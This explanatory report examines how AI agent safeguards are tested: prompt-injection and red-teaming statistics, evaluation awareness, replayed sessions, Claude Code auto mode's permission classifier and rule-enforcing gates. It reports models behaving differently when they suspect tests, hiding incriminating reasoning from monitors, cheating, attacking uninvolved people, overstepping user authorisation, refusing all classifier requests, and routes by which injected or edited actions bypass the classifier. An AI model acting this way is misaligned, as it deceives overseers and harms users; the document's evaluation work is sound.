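Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. That is the usual approach in security research, but a firm may reasonably care about the effort too. If an expert needs several days to extract one phone number from the email assistant, few people will bother. Neither the 90% figure nor the near-zero figure from the stored attacks is a forecast of the firm's losses.

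An attack budget should state how many attempts the attacker gets, what they know about the safeguard, what they see after each attempt and what they can change. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), for example, lets the attacker query the defended agent for up to 10 rounds and see its responses, but doesn't let them alter the user's task, the agent's prompt or the defence. The attacks are refined separately for each defence, so no defence benefits from facing attacks designed for another.

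### How a 0.2% chance per attempt grows

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the safety tests of a model that the company released in September 2026. In automated tests of prompt injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts, up from 96.23%. The attacker's chance per attempt therefore fell from about 3.8% to 0.2%, which is a large improvement. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success grows with their number just as the chance of harm grows with the number of tasks:

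| Independent attempts | Chance of a success at 3.8% each | Chance of a success at 0.2% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| 15 | 44% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 98% | 18% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 86% |

The improvement makes a great difference against an attacker who gives up after 15 attempts, but little difference against one who makes 1,000. An email assistant is easy to attack repeatedly because anyone who knows its address can write to it. The firm can reduce the number of attempts an attacker can make by limiting how many messages the assistant accepts from strangers, or by alerting a person after several blocked attempts.

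Real attempts are not independent, which can make the table too pessimistic or too optimistic. Suppose the 0.2% failure rate arises because the safeguard always fails in one scenario out of 500 and never fails in the rest. Someone who makes 1,000 attempts on a single scenario chosen at random still has only a 0.2% chance of succeeding, while someone who tries all 500 scenarios is certain to succeed.

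Attackers also learn from their failures, so the hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. Once an attack works, others can copy it and use it against every firm that runs the same assistant.

### What large public red-teaming found

Gray Swan Arena is a public platform where anyone can try to make AI agents break their rules. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, described a month-long competition there with 50 agents, including shopping, finance and email assistants. The agents ran on models from 10 laboratories and had more than 100 policies to follow. Participants made over 2 million attempts and caused 60,000 violations, including at least one by every agent. By these totals, about one attempt in 33 succeeded, although Zou put the rate at one in 25.

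Each agent faced about 40,000 attempts on average. Even an agent that failed independently once in 10,000 attempts would have had a 98% chance of failing at least once. Every agent failed, so none could withstand a search of that size, but this result does not show which agents were better. To compare them, a buyer needs to know how many attempts each agent withstood before its first violation.

Zou also reported that 15% to 50% of attacks, depending on the model, worked on a model other than the one they were made for. An attacker who starts with a proven attack may have a far better chance of succeeding on the first attempt than the 3% average. Because attacks can transfer between models, 50 agents broken by similar attacks are not 50 independent pieces of evidence.

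Zou noted that some recent models were making rapid progress, and later results support this. Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions in early 2026. According to OpenAI, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, averaged across target behaviours, was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The competitions took place months before Astra's release, so the result mainly shows how well Astra resists attacks made for other models, and an attacker who adapts to Astra may do better.

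### Counting searches instead of attempts

When the firm tests the email assistant against attackers, it should count each whole search as one trial, as Kaur does with an expert's hundred successive probes. Suppose three testers each send the assistant 100 hostile emails and none gets personal data out. If the firm treated these as 300 independent tests, the 95% upper limit on the chance that an email succeeds would be 1.0%. But the firm has only three searches, so the 95% upper limit on the chance that a similar search succeeds is 63%.

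If 60 testers work separately with the same budget and all fail, the limit falls to 4.9%. The firm could then claim:

> With 95% confidence, a tester of this skill who can send up to 100 emails and sees only the assistant's replies obtains personal data in at most 4.9% of searches.

This claim does not cover an attacker who is more skilled, has a larger budget or has seen the judge's prompt. It also applies only if the firm leaves the safeguard unchanged between searches.

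Automated attackers make this practical, but those that share a model and a strategy fail in similar ways. OpenAI partly addressed this problem by testing Astra against jailbreak attackers that it had kept out of training. A developer can also run a targeted attack on its own safeguard, as was done for Claude Code's auto mode. Some statistical certificates bound the risk from an attacker whose influence is limited in a stated way.

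### How often models recognise a test

Even without an attacker, a test can mislead if the agent recognises it and changes its behaviour. Evaluators usually measure this recognition, called evaluation awareness, by having another model read the agent's written reasoning and flag remarks about being tested.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers and users intend (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported lower rates for OpenAI's models. The rates appear in the Astra card and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

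| Model | Tester | Published | Share of runs with spoken awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 checkpoint | Apollo Research | July 2026 | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Apollo Research | July 2026 | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI | July 2026 | 3.2% and 9%, in two tests |
| GPT-5.5, very high reasoning effort | Apollo Research | September 2026 | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, very high reasoning effort | Apollo Research | September 2026 | 41.1% |
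| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | Apollo Research | September 2026 | 50.6% |

The rate depends on the test as well as the model. Sol's rate ranges from 3.2% to 16%, and Apollo reported two quite different figures for versions of GPT-5.5. Comparisons are reliable only within one round of testing, so the table does not show that Mythos 5.2 is twice as aware as Astra.

### Why a falling rate is ambiguous

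Sol's 16% is lower than the 43% for the GPT-5.5 checkpoint. Apollo cautioned that this could be because Sol recognises tests less often, or because it recognises them just as often and mentions it less.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) of OpenAI, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied metagaming, a broader category that covers any reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. In one test, an earlier model called o3 had a strong incentive to falsify a log. Between a late stage of capability training and the released model, stated metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Nobody can yet tell whether the model learned to be honest for the right reasons or learned to pass such tests without writing down why.

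Training a model not to mention tests would make this worse, because the model can comply by hiding its reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, raised a similar concern after testing Sol, which openly cheated on some tasks. METR found it reassuring that the cheating was visible. It could become more worried if future models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to evade detection.

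Models can also become more aware of being tested without being trained for it. During o3's capability training, which included no alignment tasks, its stated awareness of alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%.

### Two readings of a clean result

Suppose the email assistant passes 520 tests without harm, but its reasoning mentions a possible test in 96% of them. If awareness has no effect on its behaviour, all 520 tests count and the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is 0.57%. If the assistant always behaves well when it suspects a test, only the other 21 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't, and the limit is 13%. The 13% limit also assumes that the assistant had no unspoken suspicions in those 21 runs. The result therefore depends on how much awareness changes behaviour, which cannot be determined from the awareness rate alone.

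There is good evidence that awareness of being tested can change a model's behavior. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that o3's remarks about being tested causally influenced how often it misbehaved. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 connected internal signs of awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about the direction or size of the change. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misconduct in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because the model showed high awareness of being tested and the testing lasted three days.

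Other results suggest that awareness of being tested has a small effect, at least in some settings. GPT-5 took fewer covert actions overall in runs where it voiced this awareness, but *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* attributes that link to differences between the test environments. If one environment is obviously artificial and offers little temptation, while another seems real and offers a lot, pooling them makes awareness look protective even if it changes nothing within either. Apollo still could not rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in tests than in use.

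A model that recognises a test may misjudge its purpose. In one Apollo assessment of deliberate underperformance, Sol was completely wrong about the purpose in about 70% of runs. A model that guesses wrong cannot reliably produce the answer the evaluator hopes for, although the guess may still change its behaviour in other ways.

Awareness of being tested can also make behaviour worse, because a model may act carelessly if it thinks nothing is real. During a UK AISI security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm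 real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the setting a simulation. Good behaviour, however, is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

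### More realistic tests and replayed sessions

One response is to make tests harder to recognise. UK AISI built a tool for this that imitates realistic working environments. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, simulated research work inside an AI company. Their new set-up seemed less like a test than the original in 74% of comparisons, a clear but incomplete improvement on the 50% expected by chance.

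OpenAI goes further and replays real sessions. For Astra, the procedure had four steps:

1. Take a past coding task from OpenAI's own staff and keep the conversation up to the last turn.
2. Have the new model produce that last turn, while another model simulates the responses of its tools.
3. Have a monitoring model label any misconduct and grade its severity.
4. Repeat the procedure with the old model on the same tasks and compare the two.

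Across 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct, such as deleting stored data without asking, which was 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so awareness might have explained the improvement. OpenAI therefore removed every task in which either model mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so stated awareness evidently does not account for the improvement.

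Unspoken awareness of being tested could still have affected the results. The monitor also relied on the models' written reasoning to find misconduct, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information. Some of the fall in detected misconduct may therefore reflect misconduct that the monitor missed. The replays covered only OpenAI's internal coding work. When a judge had to pick the real session from a pair, it picked Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected of a perfect imitation.

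The firm could replay its own staff's past requests to the email assistant, with the sending and payment tools disconnected. This would give realistic tasks in the right proportions, but past requests contain few attacks, so the firm would still need testers to search for attacks separately.

Evaluators can also examine or alter a model's internal activity. If they suppress the internal signs of test awareness and misconduct rises, the clean result depended partly on that awareness. Because the task stays fixed, this method avoids the problem of pooling different environments. It requires access that outside evaluators often lack. Apollo Research (2026) argues that they need this access to detect awareness that does not appear in a model's written output. A buyer without it can at least ask the vendor for the harm rates in runs with and without written signs of awareness, separately for each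 kind of task.

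## A worked case: one deployed safeguard measured on several test sets

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. People who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them, so auto mode sends risky tool calls to a classifier, a model that decides in the user's place. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

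Published results for auto mode range from no successful attack in 720 attempts to 81% of out-of-scope actions missed. The two figures date from within a few months of each other.

### Three tiers and two stages

In the March design, every tool call falls into one of three tiers:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So do calls that match a narrow rule the user has set, for example one that allows a code formatter.
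2. Edits to files inside the project directory also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and file operations outside the project.

The classifier has two stages. The first outputs a single token, block or allow, and is prompted to err towards blocking. If it allows the call, the call runs. If it flags the call, the second stage reads the same material, reasons in writing and makes the final decision. The second stage can only release calls that the first has flagged, so it lowers the false-block rate but increases misses. In Anthropic's tests, it cut false blocks on ordinary calls from 8.5% to 0.4% and raised misses on real dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%.

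When a call is blocked, the agent is instructed to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user for input. Without this arrangement, even a 0.4% false-block rate would be a nuisance, because a session of 200 independent calls has a 55% chance of at least one false block.

### What the classifier sees and never sees

The March classifier read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It did not receive the agent's prose, which could have persuaded it to make a bad decision, or tool results, where an attacker might have planted instructions. As a result, it could not check where a detail came from. If the agent canceled "job abc123" and the user had never named that job, the classifier could not tell whether the agent had found the ID in a query result or made it up.

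Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made it miss more real dangerous actions. It missed the fewest when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

A separate probe scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads them. A prompt injection therefore has to get past the probe, divert the agent and produce a tool call that the classifier approves without having seen the injected text.

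The auto mode classifier gives great weight to the user's messages as evidence of permission. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, made Claude Code propose chosen calls by placing an instruction in the system prompt, and auto mode blocked some of them. When the testers put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. That may be right when a user wants the action, but a test that triggers a dangerous call by having the user ask for it shows little about how the classifier handles actions nobody requested.

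Anthropic has since given the classifier more information. According to *Choose a permission mode*, its input also includes the project's standing instructions and whether a destructive command would discard unsaved work. The classifier's default model has changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.

### The measurements side by side

Anthropic published a second round of results in August, which included attacks from two outside testers, Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In April, Ji, Li and colleagues had tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests using the AmPermBench benchmark (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated that benchmark in November on newer software (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026).

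| Published | Source | Test set | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Dangerous actions from staff sessions | 52 actions | 17% missed |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 attempts | 5.7% missed |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Ordinary staff tool calls | 10,000 calls | 0.4% falsely blocked |
| April 2026 | Ji and colleagues | AmPermBench | 253 state-changing actions, 142 out of scope | 81.0% missed, 19.8% falsely blocked |
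| August 2026 | Anthropic | Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 commands, one per tester | Auto mode caught 89%, testers 13.6% |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Apollo Research's synthetic attacks | Three datasets, sizes not given | 12% missed before hardening, 7% after |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Trajectory Labs' prompt injections | 72 scenarios, ten runs each | No success |
| November 2026 | Yang and colleagues | AmPermBench, newer software | 76 reviewed actions, 24 out of scope | 54% missed, 37% falsely blocked |

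### Fifty-two real mistakes

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". It comes from real sessions in which Claude, trying to help, went beyond what the user had authorised. Nine misses in 52 give a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%, so the true miss rate on such actions could be anywhere from about half to nearly twice the published figure.

Two features of the sample could make 17% too low. The set includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these actions to tune the first stage and to choose the classifier's inputs, so a fresh set of 52 might give a worse result.

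In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier would treat this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. Consent is less often hard to judge in synthetic data leaks, because users rarely intend to send secret keys to an unknown address. This may explain much of the gap between the 17% and 5.7% miss rates.

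To estimate how often harm gets through, a firm has to multiply the miss rate by how often its agent attempts something dangerous, and Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions produced the 52 actions. If one call in 1,000 were dangerous, a 17% miss rate would let through one harmful call in about 5,900. Over the whole interval for the miss rate, the result ranges from one in 3,300 to one in 11,000.

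### Requests that leave the limits unstated

AmPermBench contains 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, delete stored files or delete code branches. The requests vary in how specific they are, how many targets they might cover and how sensitive the environment is. In a typical case, the user asks Claude to clear out stale jobs for a range of ticket numbers, and the cluster also holds a colleague's job with one of those numbers. For each request, the benchmark lists the targets the agent may change.

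The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 were out of scope, meaning they touched a target not on the list, and auto mode let 115 of the 142 (81%) through. Ji and colleagues give a 95% interval of 73.8% to 87.4% for that rate, adjusted because several actions can come from one request.

Part of this has nothing to do with the classifier's judgment. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a job, it often edited the file in which the project recorded its jobs or stored objects. Such edits belong to the second tier, so 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%) never reached the classifier, and 51 of those were out of scope. Let b be the share of harmful actions that bypass the classifier and c the classifier's miss rate on the rest. The overall miss rate is then

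b + (1 − b) × c.

Here b is 51/142, or 36%, and c is 64/91, or 70%, which gives an overall rate of 81%. The overall rate would have been 36% even with a perfect classifier, and 47% with one that missed 17%. This gap exposes a firm whose project files control live systems, whereas in an ordinary software project version control can usually undo a bad edit.

The classifier also performed poorly on the actions it did review. It blocked 27 of the 91 out-of-scope actions (30%) and 22 of the 69 permitted ones (32%), so on these tasks a block was almost no evidence of whether the target was permitted. With auto mode, Claude completed 32.8% of the tasks safely, against 29.7% with no checks, a difference of four tasks out of 128, each run once.

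Ji and colleagues say they assigned their labels by mechanically applying the limits in each request, but Yang and colleagues dispute this. They ran the tasks on Claude Code and two rivals, Codex and Qwen Code, and found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in earlier tool outputs, so a reviewer who didn't already know the rule couldn't apply it. One such rule allowed the user to delete only their own files.

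They then added the missing rules to the requests and resubmitted the same recorded actions. Claude Code's misses fell from 16 of 24 to 2, and its false-block rate fell from 42% to 2%. When the three agents ran the whole tasks again with the rules stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. These rules were complete and correct because they came from the benchmark's answer key, whereas a busy user's rules would often be incomplete and incorrect.

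This finding is only a partial excuse for the classifier. Under Anthropic's March description, everything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, auto mode is supposed to block an agent that picks the closest match after a user says "cancel my job". By that standard, the classifier should have stopped many of these actions without knowing the hidden rule.

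Yang and colleagues' results also varied between runs. When the classifier judged the same 24 actions three times under the original requests, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. Using the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 as the classifier appeared to cut misses from ten to one, but Opus refused all 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False blocks on 224 harmless actions from another benchmark rose from 23 to 134.

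### Auto mode against people who click "approve"

In the August study, a research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer, without running the command. Testers refused 143 of these commands, and auto mode blocked 937. Auto mode blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused six that auto mode had allowed.

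Testers grew less careful as a session went on, catching about 17% of the commands early and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's catch rate stayed flat.

Developers protecting their company's database may read more carefully than paid testers in a practice environment. In Anthropic's data, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people pay attention when a decision seems to matter. But even if real developers caught four times as many commands as the testers in the study did, they would still fall well short of auto mode.

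Auto mode's 11% miss rate is much less certain as an estimate of its general miss rate. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used, and 1,053 reviews of a few commands would be weak evidence about others. A command that nothing earlier in the session led up to is also an easier case, because it lacks the partial consent that led to the classifier's errors in March.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one, and serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the manually approved ones. The difference supports the study but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, perhaps according to how risky the work was, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

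### Attacks written by outsiders

Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared one set with Anthropic, which used it to harden the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the hardened classifier on a second set that Anthropic never had. It caught about half of the attacks that the original version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the original had caught.

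That held-out result is better evidence than the fall from 12% to 7%, which was measured on both sets together and so includes attacks Anthropic had studied. But it covers only one team's style of attack. Apollo also tested both versions on the same attacks, so the result does not show how well the hardened classifier would perform against an attacker who adapted to it.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times, and no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. If all 720 runs are independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 0.4% by the zero-failure formula. If repeats of a scenario always have the same outcome, only 72 results are independent and the limit is 4.1%.

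Runs with auto mode switched off can't show which limit is closer to the truth, because only 0.09% of attacks on the Claude models succeeded on average. Over three models, that would be about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode could therefore have prevented very few attacks in this test, and the zero successes recorded with it on are mostly due to the models' own resistance.

In the comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex's own automatic reviewer had more attacks to stop. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Sol ran in Codex with full access and 5.83% of the time with the reviewer. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than against any of the models compared.

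Later in August, a researcher reported a targeted attack on auto mode that works 80% of the time, according to Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. That rate is far above either limit from the 720 attempts. The results are compatible because those limits apply to attacks like the ones in Trajectory Labs' set, and an attack unlike any of them can succeed most of the time.

### Which differences come from the software

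Most of the variation in the table comes from what the testers counted as a dangerous action. The classifier does well when an action is plainly hostile or plainly unrelated to the user's request, and badly when the action is close to what the user asked for. A firm's miss rate therefore depends on which kinds of dangerous action its agent takes. If 90% of them resembled the 52 in Anthropic's test and 10% resembled the ones the classifier reviewed in AmPermBench, the classifier would miss about 22%. With an even mix, it would miss about 44%. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their rates directly with Anthropic's 17%.

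The false-block rate varies across test sets for the same reason. Most ordinary calls are far from any limit, so the classifier blocks only 0.4% of them. In AmPermBench, permitted and forbidden targets are next to each other, so the classifier is more likely to block a permitted call.

Software changes explain less, at least as far as anyone can show. Apollo's retest is the only clean comparison, because the attacks stayed the same while the classifier changed. Between April and November, the miss rate on reviewed AmPermBench actions fell from 70% to 54%, but the November rate is based on 13 misses in 24 actions, and its 95% interval of about 35% to 72% includes the April rate. The agent had also changed, from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.5, and a program rather than a language model assigned the labels. Only 24 out-of-scope actions reached the classifier in November, compared with 91 in April,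 possibly because the newer agent oversteps less often.

Some versions have tightened the blocking rules and others have loosened them. *Choose a permission mode* records that version 2.1.195 began to block commands that reach other users' jobs on a shared cluster, a danger that AmPermBench tests. Version 2.1.203 stopped blocking every direct push to a project's main branch. Blocking an action can therefore be correct under one version's rules and a false block under a later version's.

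A test labelled "auto mode" may have used a different setup from the one Anthropic's customers run by default. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) ran the official Claude Code program but set the classifier's model to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Its results therefore apply to Anthropic's rules and prompts combined with another company's model.

### Better than what?

The August study supports the claim that auto mode lets through far fewer clearly dangerous commands than people who approve requests out of habit. The testers let through 910 such commands, nearly eight times as many as the 116 auto mode let through. This comparison doesn't depend on how often agents attempt such commands, because the testers and auto mode reviewed the same ones.

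In practice, the ratio holds only if the agent attempts about as many dangerous actions in both modes. Auto mode lets it work unattended for longer, so it may attempt more. It would have to attempt nearly eight times as many before the advantage disappeared. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode produce about 25% more code changes, which suggests a far smaller increase.

How auto mode compares also depends on what it replaces. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with all permission checks switched off, and for those users any working classifier is an improvement. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command, and no published test compares it with such reviewers.

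The 116 commands that auto mode let through in its most favourable comparison refute an absolute claim such as "auto mode stops dangerous actions". A claim that it misses at most a given share of dangerous actions would need to specify the population of actions, and no single bound covers all the test sets in the table. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", which comes close to a universal claim. Wu then made a comparative claim, that the main risks are far lower than with the average human reviewer. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but points to the remaining 11% and asks for more independent confirmation on prompt injection.

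Anthropic's written statements are more cautious than that remark. In March it said auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". The August announcement says auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The documentation says auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

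According to the same documentation, if a user tells Claude not to push any code, the classifier treats this as a reason to block pushes. But it rereads the instruction from the conversation at every check, and the instruction can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. For "a hard guarantee", Anthropic tells users to write a deny rule, which Claude Code enforces in every mode without using the classifier.

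## Rules enforced by code: what is proved and what is assumed

A deny rule in Claude Code is a small deterministic gate. Ordinary code compares each proposed action with a fixed rule and always gives the same answer for the same input. Such a gate can also keep a record of whatever the rule depends on, such as the amount already sent to a supplier that day, and block any action that would break the rule. Because the model's reasoning plays no part in the decision, a prompt injection that changes what the agent proposes can't change which actions the gate allows.

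Suppose the email and payments assistant has a cap of £1,000 per recipient per day. The gate starts each recipient's total at zero every day. It allows a transfer only if that would bring the total to at most £1,000, and then adds the amount to the total. If the assistant proposes transfers of £400, £500, £200 and £100 to one supplier, the gate allows the first two, blocks the third because it would bring the total to £1,100, and allows the fourth.

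The total starts within the cap, and the gate allows no transfer that would take it over, so the total stays within the cap after any number of transfers. This proof covers every possible sequence of requests, including ones no tester would think of, which no number of passed tests could do.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

In the technical sense, a safety property is a rule for which every violation occurs within a finite stretch of behaviour, and nothing the agent does later can undo it. The payment cap is a safety property because the rule is broken as soon as a transfer exceeds the cap.

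Ray, whose July 2026 study supplied the assistant example, requires a gate to stop every violation without blocking or altering any run of actions that keeps the rule. Ray proves that a gate can do this for a given rule if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can determine, from its records and the facts available to it, whether the behaviour so far is still acceptable.

If the rule is a safety property, the gate can enforce it by checking each proposed action and refusing any that would complete a violation. For the other direction of the proof, suppose the rule is not a safety property. Then some endless run breaks the rule, even though after any finite number of steps it could still have continued in a way that kept the rule. The gate has to allow every action in this run, because blocking one might interfere with a run that keeps the rule. It therefore allows the whole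 run, which breaks the rule.

A gate that can rewrite actions, for example by reducing a transfer to fit under the cap, may get in the agent's way less often. Ray shows that it still can't enforce any additional rules.

### The assistant's rules, one at a time

The gate can enforce the payment cap exactly if it reads the date from a trusted clock. If the agent could set the date, it could start a new day whenever it reached the cap. A limit of £1,000 per recipient also does not stop a fraudster with ten accounts from receiving £10,000 in a day.

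Time-outs can also let the assistant exceed the cap. If the gate adds a transfer to the total only after the bank confirms it, a transfer that went through but timed out isn't counted, and a retry can take the real total over the cap. The gate should therefore count each transfer when allowing it, and subtract the amount only if the bank confirms that no money moved.

The gate needs only one bit of memory to enforce revocation. When the user revokes access, the gate sets the bit and from then on refuses every email and transfer. The revocation signal must reach the gate directly, because if the assistant has to pass it on, the guarantee depends on the assistant doing so.

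In the rule about personal data, code can check only whether the recipient is on the approved list. The judge decides whether the text contains personal data, so the gate can guarantee only that the assistant never sends text the judge has flagged to an unapproved recipient. If the judge misses personal data in Polish, the gate will let every such email through, even though it is working correctly. Because the judge is fallible, Ray can offer at most a bound on the chance of a violation, under statistical assumptions.

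The firm can get an exact guarantee by changing the rule to "never email anyone who is not on the approved list". The gate doesn't need a judge to apply this rule, and personal data in Polish can't reach an unapproved recipient by email. But the gate also blocks every harmless email to a new customer until somebody adds the address to the list. That may suit a payroll department, but a sales team could hardly work that way.

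### Why a gate cannot ensure that every payment is eventually confirmed

Suppose the firm adds the rule that a confirmation to the customer must eventually follow every payment. This is not a safety property. However long a payment has gone unconfirmed, a confirmation could still arrive, so no finite stretch of behaviour is enough to show that the rule has been broken.

Ray uses this rule to show the limit of a gate that acts before an irreversible payment. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the gate can't take the money back. If it blocks the payment, it may stop one that the assistant would have confirmed a moment later. In theoretical work on program monitors, an "edit automaton" solves this by holding the payment and releasing it when the confirmation arrives. That works only if the payment can wait and it makes sense to confirm it beforehand.

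A firm can often find a similar rule that a gate can enforce, such as "after a payment, take at most ten other actions before sending the confirmation". The gate would refuse an eleventh action until the assistant sent the confirmation. Even this rule doesn't guarantee a confirmation, because the assistant might stop acting. A deadline in hours is harder to enforce, because time passes whatever the gate does.

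### Rules that nobody can fully check in advance

A firm that writes its own rules will want to check that each one can apply. A typing error might produce a rule that no sequence of actions could break, and such a rule would never make the gate block an action. But Ray proves that for some rule languages, no program can do this check correctly for every set of rules.

The difficulty comes from counters that can go down as well as up. With two such counters, and the ability to test whether each is at zero, a set of rules can imitate any computer program. Deciding whether a rule can ever apply is then as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can do that. The gate can still apply such rules to each action as it comes, but the firm can no longer be sure that it can check them all beforehand.

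Ray also identifies a more limited language in which the check always finishes, though it may take a long time. Its counters only go up, and a rule may compare a counter with a fixed number but not with another counter. Once a recipient's total has passed the cap, its exact size no longer matters, so there are only finitely many cases to check. The checker also needs to follow only one recipient, because the same rule applies to all of them. The language can express spending caps, quotas, revocation and "authenticate before access". It can't express a cap on a total that falls when a supplier refunds a payment, so the firm may prefer to leave refunds out of the total.

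### Agent-C and the meaning of 100% conformance

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C that enforces rules about the order of tool calls. A developer might require, for example, that an agent look up a customer's identity before it opens an order, and that the order belong to that customer. When the agent proposes a call, Agent-C takes the following steps:

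1. It adds the call to the record of earlier calls and translates the record and the rules into logical formulas.
2. An automatic solver checks whether any continuation of that record could satisfy all the rules.
3. If the solver finds that one could, the call runs. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C returns keeps the record compliant in this sense. They tested it on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports November 2026 tests of a related system on a later version of those tasks and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer jobs with files and documents. Both systems kept every written rule in every test.

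| System, test and agent's model | Tasks with no rule broken, no safeguard | Same, with the system | Tasks completed within the rules, no safeguard | Same, with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, shop, Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Agent-C, shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Agent-C, airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Soteria, shop, Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.7% | 100% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
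| Soteria, airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0% | 100% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Soteria, Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.8% | 100% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

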